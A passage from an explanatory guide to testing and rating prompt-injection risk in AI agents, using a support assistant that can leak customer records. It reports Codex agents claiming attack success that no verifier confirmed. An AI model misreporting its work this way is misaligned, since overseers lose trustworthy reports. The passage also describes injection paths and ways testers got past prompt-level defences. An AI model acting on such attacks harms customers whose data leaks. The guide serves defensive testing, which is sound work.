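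SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* has a similar list for investigating incidents and usefully adds a record of where the agent's output went next. There is no settled standard yet, and MeriTalk reports that NIST still plans to examine what its guidance on logs should require for AI systems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October practices call for organisations to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) as far as an investigation needs them. A company that rents its model from a provider can't do that and must rely on the version name and the trace.

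Even with a complete file, an engineer may not be able to reproduce a leak exactly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes this as a problem for investigators, because a model may produce different outputs under similar conditions. If an engineer sends the test email once and nothing leaks, the original finding still stands, since the trace and receipt prove that the leak happened at least once. Deciding how many repeats are enough requires considering the attack's success rate.

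Each repeat should start from the same clean state, because text left in the assistant's memory or the customer notes by an earlier test may change the result. *From Runnable to Verifiable* reran each demonstration on a clean copy of the system, either unchanged or with repairs to the surrounding environment. The attack and the check for success had to stay the same.

### Marked dummy data and a test destination

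Testers can show that path 1 works without using a real customer's data. They can add an invented customer, B, to a test database and put a marker in B's record, such as a long random string that appears nowhere else. They then write to the assistant as another invented customer, A, from a mailbox they own. If B's marker arrives in A's mailbox, the record has left the system.

A language model can invent a convincing customer record, which a tester might easily mistake for a leak. The marker guards against this because the model can't guess a long random string. The marker must not appear in the test email, and each run needs a new one so that text left over from an earlier run doesn't look like a fresh leak. Testers should also read the replies, because the assistant could leave out the marker and describe B's orders in its own words.

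Opening one dummy record is enough to show that the attack path works. Opening all 40,000 real records would expose customers without making the finding any more certain. *ATOBench* likewise instructs its agents to gather enough evidence to prove a behaviour without extracting data in bulk.

If testers own the destination, they can read its logs and nothing reaches a third party, although there are further limits on what testers may touch. The company's controls must also treat the destination as external. Mail to the company's own domain might bypass a filter on outgoing mail, in which case the test would provide little evidence about mail to outsiders. Adding an exception to let the test messages through would weaken the evidence in the same way.

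Marked data can also be useful after release. The Vanguard USA reports that the October practices suggest placing planted markers, commonly called canaries, to detect agents that have gained access outside their intended bounds. No genuine customer needs B's record, so any lookup of it in the live system should raise an alarm.

### Checking the agent's account against the logs

If a tester asks the assistant whether it sent B's record, the answer comes from the same model that is being tested and could be wrong. The assistant might report sending a reply that the mail server rejected. It might also deny sending one that arrived, if an attacker's instructions told it to hide the leak.

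Agents that carry out security tests have the same weakness. Liang and colleagues examined 216 Codex runs and found 92 in which Codex declared the task complete although the verifier had confirmed no attack. *ProtoArena* requires more than an agent's own report of success, and a run that fails the measured test remains a failure even if a language model reviews it favourably.

The account therefore has to be checked against logs that the agent can't alter. NIST's design tenets for agent identity, published in October 2026, include a tamper-evident record of the agent's actions (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). Changes to a tamper-evident record leave traces, but they are still possible. The support assistant has no tool for editing files, so it probably can't alter its harness log. A coding agent with a command line might be able to edit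 a log on its own machine, so its harness should send each entry to another system immediately.

A log also has to show who acted. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, told NIST that when an agent logs in with a person's credentials, audit logs can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. Similarly, if other software used the support assistant's service account, the database log would prove that something opened B's record, but not that the assistant did.

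Testers compare the tool call, the control's decision and the destination's record to tell whether an attempt was blocked or took effect. If the log contains a call and a refusal, and nothing arrived, the control blocked the attempt. If nothing arrived but the log contains a call and no refusal, the result is unresolved, because the message may be delayed or in a spam folder. If the model never made the call, the test doesn't show whether the control works. Testers can check the control separately by sending the forbidden call to the tool themselves.

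An error message doesn't necessarily mean the attack failed. In path 2, the attacker's web server could reply that the page doesn't exist, and the harness would log a failed request, even though the customer's data had already left in the web address. The testers need the server's log to see that the data left, which is another reason to own the destination.

B's record may still be in the conversation log even if a control stops the assistant's reply to A, so testers should check the log too. OpenAI advises keeping the attempt, the policy decision and the later effects together, with identifiers that connect them.

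### The evidence file for path 1

The invented file below is for the unrepaired support assistant, which has no independent control on this path.

| | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System examined | Source code and permissions, without a run | Release model with stand-in tools, which return dummy data and send nothing | Full copy of the release configuration, with dummy records |
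| Input | None | Hostile email from A | The same email |
| Trace | None | Model requests B's record and writes a reply to A containing it | The same steps, using the real tools |
| Control's decision | No check on whose record the tool opens | Not tested | No refusal logged |
| Receipt | None | None | Reply in A's mailbox, with B's marker |

The grade 2 file would justify repairing the lookup tool at once, because the missing check is a flaw whatever the model does, and adding it may take less work than proving that an attack succeeds. The reviewers couldn't yet justify telling the risk owner that strangers can obtain customer records, because they haven't seen the model request one and may have overlooked a check elsewhere, for instance in the database.

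At grade 3, the reviewers can conclude that the model doesn't reliably refuse this request, so nobody should count its training as protection. They can't conclude that data would leave, because the stand-in tools might accept a call that the real ones would reject. If the company changes the model, the reviewers will have to repeat this test, but the flaw in the lookup tool will remain until someone fixes it.

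The grade 4 file would justify stating plainly that one customer can obtain another's record from the assistant as the company plans to release it. It proves this for only one dummy record. The claim that all 40,000 records are exposed still depends on the service account's permissions and the missing check, which are grade 2 evidence, and the reviewers should say so. The file would lose its grade if the testers had switched off a filter that will be on at release. Using a different mailbox address wouldn't matter, as long as the controls treated it the same way.

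Grade 5 would require a real customer's record to have reached someone who shouldn't have it. A leak from another company's assistant would show that this kind of attack can work, but it wouldn't change path 1's grade. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a survey of agent security, reports that evidence from real use is scarce in the research too.

If such a leak occurred, the company couldn't inspect the stranger's mailbox and would depend on its own records of outgoing mail and web requests. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak, an executive at the security company LevelBlue, describes a similar difficulty with employees' unapproved use of AI. She says logs of outbound connections are often the clearest evidence of what left and when, but companies have frequently lost them by the time her team arrives. Before releasing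 the assistant, the company should decide how long to keep these logs.

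## Attack success rates and how to state confidence

The grade 4 file for path 1 proves that the assistant can leak a record, but the company can't tell from one leak how many attempts an attacker would need. To find out, testers repeat the attack and calculate its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate covers only attacks, so a rate of 3 per cent doesn't mean that 3 per cent of the assistant's conversations will leak data. Most people who write to a support address aren't attacking it.

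### What the rate counts

Testers have to decide what counts as one attempt. For the support assistant, it could be a single email, a conversation of several emails, or everything one attacker sends in a day. If an attacker sends ten emails in a day and only the tenth works, the success rate is 10 per cent per email and 100 per cent per day.

They also set the attacker's budget of attempts, time and computing power. Developers often publish the chance that at least one of 10 or 15 attempts succeeds, which can't be lower than the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

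Attacks may be fixed or adaptive. A fixed test uses a list of attacks written in advance, so it is easy to repeat and useful for checking that an update hasn't undone a repair. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how each attempt fails and changes the next one. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker adapts over several rounds. The agent under attack starts afresh each time, so only the attacker learns. When they scored only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0 and 1 per cent, a figure that leaves out anything the attacker achieved by learning.

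Finally, testers define success. For path 1, an attack succeeds when customer B's marker arrives in customer A's mailbox. Counting every lookup of B's record would probably give a higher rate, since the model might open the record and then leave it out of the reply. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attack, used a stricter definition in a public competition with more than 272,000 attempts. Attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against every model, but the rates would have been higher if obvious hijackings had counted. Concealment matters little for path 1, because the person reading the reply is the attacker.

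### Path 1: 6 leaks in 200 runs

Suppose the testers run the path 1 attack 200 times against the unrepaired assistant, and B's marker reaches A's mailbox in 6 runs. The observed rate is 3 per cent. Another 200 runs might produce 3 leaks or 10, so the testers should report a range as well.

The exact 95 per cent interval for six leaks in 200 runs is about 1.1 to 6.4 per cent. "Exact" means that the method uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in a fixed number of independent attempts. If the true rate were 1.1 per cent, the test would produce six or more leaks only about 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 6.4 per cent, six or fewer leaks would be about as rare. If testers repeated the test many times, at least 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

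An attacker can also repeat the attack. At a rate of 3 per cent, each attempt fails with probability 0.97, and 100 independent attempts all fail with probability 0.97^100. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95, or 95 per cent.

An attacker who makes 100 attempts would probably succeed at least once at any rate within the interval. The chance is about 67 per cent at the bottom of the interval, and success is almost certain at the top. Sending 100 emails is easy for an attacker. If the company could reliably stop an attacker after ten emails, the chance of at least one success at a 3 per cent rate would fall to about 26 per cent, although an attacker with several mailboxes might get around the limit.

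### After the filter: no leaks in 300 runs

The company now adds an input filter that blocks emails resembling an attack. The testers run the attack 300 more times and see no leaks. Reporting the success rate as zero would be a mistake, because an attack that rarely succeeds could easily fail 300 times in a row.

To see what the result does rule out, let *p* be the true success rate. The chance of no leaks in 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^300. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5 per cent:

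(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so 300*p* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/300, or 1 per cent. The same reasoning gives a bound of about 3/*n* for any test with *n* independent runs and no successes. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three.

The true rate may be far below 1 per cent, but these 300 runs are too few to distinguish that from a rate close to the bound. If the rate were 1 per cent, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 per cent attack success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

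To show by testing alone, with the same 95 per cent confidence, that an attacker making 100 attempts has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding even once, the testers would need about 5,800 runs without a leak. Repairing the lookup tool would probably take less effort.

The filter has almost certainly helped against the emails in the test. If the rate were still 3 per cent, the chance of 300 failed attacks in a row would be about one in 10,000. But if the engineers built the filter by studying the six emails that worked, the second test should use emails they haven't seen. The testers also need to send genuine customer emails, since a filter that blocks everything would get the same score. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) gives the example of PromptGuard, a detection tool that blocked most attacks of one kind, but the agent behind it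 finished only 16.19 per cent of its users' tasks while under attack.

### Why repeated attempts break the sums

The calculations above assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect another, neither of which is quite true of language models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test of an older Anthropic model in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. At that rate, at least one of 10 independent attempts would succeed about 38 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 about 99 per cent of the time. The measured figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent.

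The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. An agent that has resisted 99 attacks in a particular situation will probably resist the next one too, so the average success rate over easy and hard targets rises more slowly than the formula predicts. That average understates the risk to a company whose agent is one of the easy targets.

The 200 runs could have the same problem. Suppose they were 20 different emails sent ten times each, and all six leaks came from one email. That email works 60 per cent of the time. An attacker who finds it has about a 94 per cent chance of success within three attempts, so the 3 per cent average would be badly misleading.

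Repeating attacks also makes a sample look larger than it is. If the 300 runs after the filter were 30 emails sent ten times each, and each email always gave the same result, the testers would have learned only as much as from 30 runs. The upper bound would be about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Testers should report the number of different attacks, the number of runs and the results for each attack.

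Attacks that are worded differently may still be the same attack. Help Net Security describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, who ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with three attacks that weren't in either collection. In its worst result, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other version.

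Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers picked ones where the original model was known to be weak. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of their four setups. They attribute the gap at least partly to tools that find a trick and keep rewording it. A company told that its agent has withstood thousands of attacks should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

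No sample can cover a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers described attacks that plant false facts instead of instructions. The agent carries on with its user's task but relies on something untrue, such as the wrong sender for an email. Most defences against prompt injection look for planted instructions, so they miss these attacks. The 0-in-300 result gives no upper bound on how often such an attack would succeed against the support assistant, because none of the test emails contained one. The repaired lookup tool might still resist these attacks, provided the harness takes the sender's address from the mail system and never from the model.

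### NVIDIA's study of a research assistant

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of measurements with a fully described design. Researchers from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which follows a fixed series of steps to search documents and the web and write a report.

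The study used 22 scenarios, each with an attacker's goal and a point where hostile text enters. It ran 21 attacks per scenario, five times each because the model's output varies, for a total of 2,310 runs. Each run was scored at three points (the first summary, the revised summary and the final report), which gave 6,930 measurements. These measurements are far from independent, because they come from only 462 different attacks, with 15 measurements per attack.

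Much of the difficulty of attacking such an assistant is getting it to find the hostile page. Ghosh and colleagues skipped this step by inserting the hostile text directly into the search results. Testers of path 2 could do the same to learn how the assistant behaves once it has read a hostile page, but they would have to report their result as the success rate among attacks that reach the model.

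Each measurement is a risk score from 0 to 1, and some scenarios give 0.5 for partial success, so the averages are not quite success rates. The mean score for attacks hidden in search results fell from 0.38 at the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, while the mean for attacks typed in by the user rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. Measuring only the first summary would have made the risk from search results look more than twice as high, which is a good reason to measure the final effect.

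The averages also hide individual successes, which matter because an attacker who can try several attacks needs only one to work. At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. The team then added a rule to the assistant's instructions against including unrelated links or text, and retested four scenarios in which it had done badly. The mean score fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in each of the four.

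Another language model did much of the scoring. As a check, people labelled 99 of the final reports, and the model gave exactly the same score in 76.8 per cent of cases. Its average score was 0.27, against 0.30 for the human labellers. The path 1 test avoids this source of error because a marker either reaches the mailbox or doesn't. The research assistant's tools could only search, so the study offers little evidence about agents that can send email or change records.

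### Adaptive attacks on published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers from a model). Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team matched the attack to each defence, drawing on four families: mathematical optimisation using the model's internals, reinforcement learning, automated search, and human attackers in a competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

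Two of the defences make the user's request stand out from the untrusted text. Against them, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an automated search that adapted its attacks to the defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The measured success rate can therefore depend heavily on the attack method, even when the model, defence and tasks stay the same.

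Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They also tested each defence with the setup from its original paper, and warn that the numbers may not be comparable between defences. The results therefore don't show how often a real attacker would defeat the support assistant's filter, but they are a good reason to ignore a low attack success rate measured only with fixed attacks. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already found something similar in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, where they bypassed each of eight agent defences more than half the time.

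Researchers have since developed stronger defences, but adaptive testing still finds weaknesses that fixed tests miss. The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH team built PIPETTE, a training system that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent on the results. Help Net Security reports that after this training, ready-made attacks succeeded on less than half a per cent of attempts on average. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries exploited up to 10 per cent of the 40 known weak spots.

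Controls outside the model also need adaptive tests. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report that recent research has converged on enforcing security outside the model instead of training the model to refuse planted instructions. They set out to test such defences adaptively.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, likewise concluded from its own experiments that evaluations need to be adaptive. For the support assistant, that means telling a skilled tester how the filter works and giving them time to beat it. The review should record how long the tester had, how many attempts they made and what they knew, because failing to beat the filter in two weeks is much stronger evidence than failing in an afternoon.

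### Rates in developers' system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety test results. Several now include prompt injection success rates from Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) estimates an 8.5 per cent chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, which are 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts and 0.2 per cent for a single attempt. OpenAI's version of the test used 1,810 attacks. Anthropic's used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed.

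| Model | Reported by | Attacks in the set | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 1,130 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 1,810 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,810 | 8.5% |

The two middle rows concern the same model. Its rate is 20.0 per cent in one company's test and 27.0 in the other's, so part of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra may come from the tests. The change of attacks may not affect both models equally, so scaling Astra's figure down in proportion, to about 6 per cent, would be unreliable. The safeguards may also differ, since OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. Comparisons within one company's test are more reliable. In these, Astra appears to resist the attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5 appears to do better than its predecessor Opus 4.8, whose rate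 was 5.5 per cent.

A model's attack success rate can vary just as much between tests by the same developer. Schneier on Security reports a rate of 0.5 per cent for one attempt against Opus 4.8 on the Gray Swan benchmark. For the same model in a coding environment with an adaptive attacker, VentureBeat reports 7.03 per cent, or 2.09 per cent with added safeguards, and far higher rates for browser use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than when typed directly into a chat. The support assistant's attackers would use email and web pages, so a rate for direct attacks would be the wrong one to quote.

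OpenAI also runs an internal test in which Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. That figure is an average per query, so it would look far better than a rate over 15 attempts even if the attacks were the same.

Zeros in system cards need the same treatment as the zero in the filter test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. The rule of three would put the upper bound at about 2.3 per cent of scenarios if those 129 were a random sample of what the agent will meet, but they probably aren't, because testers choose scenarios on purpose. OpenAI warns that observing no failures in its own tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings.

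Published attack success rates can help a company choose between versions of a model and roughly judge how much to rely on the model's own resistance. They can't replace a test of the support assistant, because no developer's test included its tools, instructions or filter.

### Low, moderate and high confidence

The interval around a success rate covers only the uncertainty from a limited number of runs. The reviewers' confidence in a finding also depends on the kind of evidence they have, the attacks they tried and whether anyone else has reproduced the result. The labels below are a working convention, like the evidence grades.

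| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence grade | 1 or 2 | 3, or 4 with gaps in the file | 4 or 5, with a complete file |
| Sample | No runs, or a handful | Enough runs for a useful interval | Enough that either end of the interval leads to the same decision |
| Coverage | One attack, or rewordings of it | Several techniques, all fixed | Several techniques and an adaptive attacker who knew the controls |
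| Independent reproduction | None | The same team repeated the result | Someone outside the team repeated it from the evidence file |

The confidence label is set by the weakest row that matters to the claim, and which rows matter varies by claim. Narrow coverage doesn't reduce confidence that a leak is possible, because one technique is enough to show that, but coverage matters a great deal when the claim is that leaks are rare. A claim about code can deserve high confidence without any runs if two engineers have read the code and agree.

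Confidence therefore belongs to a particular claim, not to the test as a whole. Suppose an engineer from another team has reproduced the path 1 leak from the evidence file, but nobody has yet tried adaptive attacks. The two tests would support these claims:

| Claim | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One customer can obtain another's record from the unrepaired assistant | High | The marker arrived six times, and an outsider to the team reproduced the leak |
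| The fixed attacks succeed about 3 per cent of the time | Moderate | 200 runs give a usable interval, but only one team measured the rate |
| The filter keeps an attacker's success rate below 1 per cent | Low | Nobody has tried to get around the filter |

The last claim has the least support, even though it has the largest sample. Another 300 runs with the same emails would narrow the interval without changing the confidence label. A week of testing with an adaptive attacker could raise that label or show that the claim is false.

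Independent reproduction is the requirement companies are most likely to skip, because it takes time from people who have other work. Its results are easier to interpret if the original test changed only one thing at a time. If testers change the model and the filter together, neither they nor anyone who repeats the test can tell which one made the difference. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method that changes one thing at a time, from a study of 14 models.

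### Confidence and likelihood

Likelihood is how often the reviewers expect the harm to happen in use. People often confuse it with confidence, for example by calling a rare problem "low confidence" or assuming that a well-proven problem must be common.

Suppose the repaired lookup tool identifies customers by email address, and a few married couples share one. When either spouse writes, the tool opens both records, and the assistant may put details from the wrong one in its reply. The engineers can see the cause in the code, the leak occurs repeatedly in tests with dummy couples, and another team reproduces it from the file. The reviewers should have high confidence in this finding but rate the likelihood of a leak as low, because very few of the 40,000 customers share an address and only some of their emails would trigger it.

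On path 2, the assistant may fetch hundreds of web pages a day, so leaks might be frequent if instructions on a page can make it send out a customer's record. Until someone tests this path, the reviewers can judge it only from the diagram and the permissions, so they would record a possibly high likelihood with low confidence and ask for a test. More tests of the shared addresses would waste time, because the reviewers already know that leak is real and roughly how rare it is.

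## Rating severity and recording residual risk

Severity is how much harm an attack path or agent mistake could do. Reviewers judge it by completed effects, not attempts.

### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI uses two other measures alongside the blast radius, which counts only the harm that enforced controls leave possible. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, every action it can take and every place it can send data. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can cause before a person or another control has to make an independent decision.

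The unrepaired support assistant has no independent control on what it can reach and no limit on lookups per session. Its blast radius therefore equals its reachable surface, and the maximum completed effect of path 1 is that a stranger receives every customer's record without anyone at the company making a decision.

If staff had to approve every reply, the maximum completed effect of path 1 would be reduced to a draft that nobody outside can read. But the reachable surface would stay the same, and path 2 would still let records out in web requests. Reviewers should determine the maximum completed effect for each exit and rate the agent by the worst one.

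OpenAI also asks which outcomes would be irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect. The company using the assistant can't recall a record that a stranger has read, but it can honour the refund promised in path 3, at a cost limited by the price of the order. Staff can find a record leaked by path 1 in the sent mail. A leak by path 2 is harder to detect because the record is inside one of perhaps hundreds of web addresses that the assistant requests each day. This is a reason to rate path 2 as more severe than path 1, even for the same record.

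Slow detection allows more damage when an agent works fast. At one lookup every five seconds, an attacker could collect 720 records in an hour. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, who propose counting "attack surface minutes", the time a vulnerability stays exploitable before controls contain it. They also recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning alerts for abnormal behaviour. A newly released assistant won't have that data, so reviewers shouldn't use those alerts to justify a lower severity rating.

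### Exploitability along the path, impact at the goal

Security teams often rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with its impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS rates one flaw at a time, but an attack on an agent usually takes several steps.

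Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, adapt CVSS to whole attack paths. They draw an attack tree for each goal, attach controls to it, and give every step an exploitability score with the formula from CVSS version 3.1:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV is the attack vector (whether the attacker can work over a network or has to be closer), AC is the attack's complexity, PR is the privileges it requires, and UI is whether a legitimate user has to do something. CVSS assigns a number to each rating. A low-complexity attack over the internet that needs no privileges and no action by a user scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi's framework is for systems still at the design stage, so they take the ratings from published vulnerabilities that resemble each step.

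An OR node takes the highest score among its branches, because the attacker will choose the easiest branch. An AND node takes the lowest, because the hardest requirement sets the difficulty. When one stage has to come before another, the path takes the lower of the two scores. Impact is added only once, at the goal, because the same step may lead to several goals and adding impact at every step would count the same harm repeatedly.

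Nagaraja and Bahsi's case study is a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians using health records and outside tools. An attacker might try to interfere with medical procedures, leak records or block access to them. For prompt injection that leads to unsafe medical guidance, they list five ways to gain control of what reaches the model, such as hijacking a user's computer. The easiest of these and the injection itself both score 3.89 for exploitability. Adding an impact score of 3.60 and rounding up gives 7.5, which is high severity under CVSS. They then recalculate the score with different controls.

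| Controls added | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Sessions tied to a known device, to stop the easiest way in | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Controls on all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Cleaned-up input and separate channels for instructions and data | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Controls on all five ways in, plus human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Human approval is in the framework's most expensive category, but it doesn't improve the score here because the attacker's ways in are already as hard to get through as the approval step. Nagaraja and Bahsi still see a use for it as a last check on high-impact clinical actions. The table can help a team avoid paying for a control that adds little, provided the scores are realistic.

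The new scores are assumptions about what each control would do, since nobody attacked a working system. Before any controls are applied, 13 of the 15 branches in the case study score exactly 7.5, so the scores give an engineer little idea where to start. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this partly to their focus on attacks over a network, and describe the scores as primarily a "ranking and comparison tool". They also acknowledge that CVSS 3.1 can't represent some problems with language models, such as endless loops of tool calls, so they approximated these.

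One of the framework's rules can lower an injection's score because of a control that an attacker would avoid. Under this rule, an injection counts as complex if at least half of the ways in are complex. In one of the paper's examples, there are two easy ways in, and a control makes one of them harder. The score falls, although the attacker could still use the other way in.

The framework's main drawback for the support assistant is that controls can't change the impact score. It would treat a limit on lookups as making the attack harder, but the impact score wouldn't reflect the drop from 40,000 exposed records to one. Controls that detect attacks don't affect the scoring at all. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave them out because an alert doesn't make a single successful attack harder, but they recognise that faster detection reduces the harm.

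### How NIST and OWASP rate risk

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) takes a wider view than CVSS, covering threats, vulnerabilities, the impact on an organisation's work and the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability. NIST places assessment after framing the risk and before responding to it and monitoring it. CVSS can help with the technical part of the assessment, but the company has to judge for itself what losing customer records would mean for its business.

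OWASP has a scoring system designed for agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which reached version 0.8 in March 2026. It starts with a CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for features of the agent that could make the flaw more dangerous:

Uplift = (10 − C) × (F ÷ 10) × T

Score = (C + uplift) × M

C is the CVSS score, which must come from version 4.0. This version suits agents because it rates harm to other connected systems separately, and agents connect many systems. F is the total for ten features, including autonomy, tools and memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

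Suppose the flaw behind path 1 has a CVSS score of 7.0 and the assistant's features total 5.5. The testers have made the attack work, so the uplift is 3 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 1.6, and the score is 8.6, which OWASP calls high. A strong control would multiply that score by 0.67, reducing it to 5.8, or medium. OWASP says the 0.67 is provisional and was agreed among the designers, so the size of the reduction has not been measured.

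The ten features can also miss what makes a particular agent dangerous. An agent with a fixed service account scores 0 for identity because it can't take on other roles while it runs, but the support assistant's fixed account lets it open any customer's record. The uplift still helps in choosing the right repair. If a flaw scores 2.1 in CVSS and 7.1 in AIVSS, OWASP advises restricting the agent before working on the flaw itself.

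### The objection to multiplying ranks

Many companies rate risks on a matrix, scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. But these scores are ordinal, which means they only put things in order. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

Suppose the assistant leaks one record a week, which the company rates 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact. The company also expects a leak of all 40,000 records once in ten years, which it rates 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Multiplying the ratings gives both risks a score of 5, but the weekly leak exposes 52 records a year, while the rare one exposes an average of 4,000 a year.

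The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* objects to a table in NIST's guide that combines two likelihood ratings into one. It suggests a replacement table, calculated by multiplying the ends of the ratings' numerical ranges and taking the midpoint of each resulting range. It also quotes a footnote in NIST's guide that answers the objection by explaining that "likelihood" means a score, and that assessors don't define a likelihood function in the statistical sense.

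On that reading, a matrix sorts risks into rough groups without measuring them. This is a reasonable defence of matrices when there are no figures, and few companies know how many people will attack their support desk. But it doesn't justify treating two risks as equal just because their scores multiply to the same number.

OWASP warns that its AIVSS scores are ordinal and should not be averaged, although the formula that produces them multiplies ordinal ratings. It tells assessors to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical, but 6.8 and 7.2 as different because one is medium and the other high, even though the gaps are almost the same size. Reviewers can use the bands for a first sort, but they should record the real quantities beside them, such as the number of records exposed and how long a leak might go unnoticed.

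### How each control changes the risk

Some controls make a harmful action less frequent, while others limit the harm it can do. Reviewers need to know which kind they have before they lower a rating.

| Control | What it changes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | How often the model requests a harmful action | Every action the permissions allow |
| Filter | How often hostile text reaches the model, or protected data passes a checkpoint | Anything the filter fails to recognise |
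| Permission check at the data source | Which records the agent can open | Misuse of the records it may open |
| Outbound allowlist (a list of permitted destinations) | Where the agent can send data | Leaks through permitted destinations |
| Human approval | Which actions need a person's decision first | Leaks by other routes, and mistaken approvals |

The measures in the first two rows can make a leak less likely, but neither reduces the maximum completed effect, because one hostile email that gets through can do as much damage as before.

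The best evidence on how well these controls withstand attack comes from NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which reports on six months of assessments by the company's AI Red Team, mostly of agents that people use through a chat window. The most common defence was an instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking its inputs or outputs. The team routinely got past both. Often the testers only had to say that they were administrators or were debugging the system. They also led agents towards a harmful action over several messages, or asked for something that looked routine, such as installing a software package that ran the testers' code.

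Limits outside the model worked better. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. Where the network blocked unapproved destinations, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. Even then, they could often get passwords and access tokens, because the agent could read them and repeated them in the chat. Similarly, an allowlist for the support assistant's web requests wouldn't stop the assistant from leaking information in a reply.

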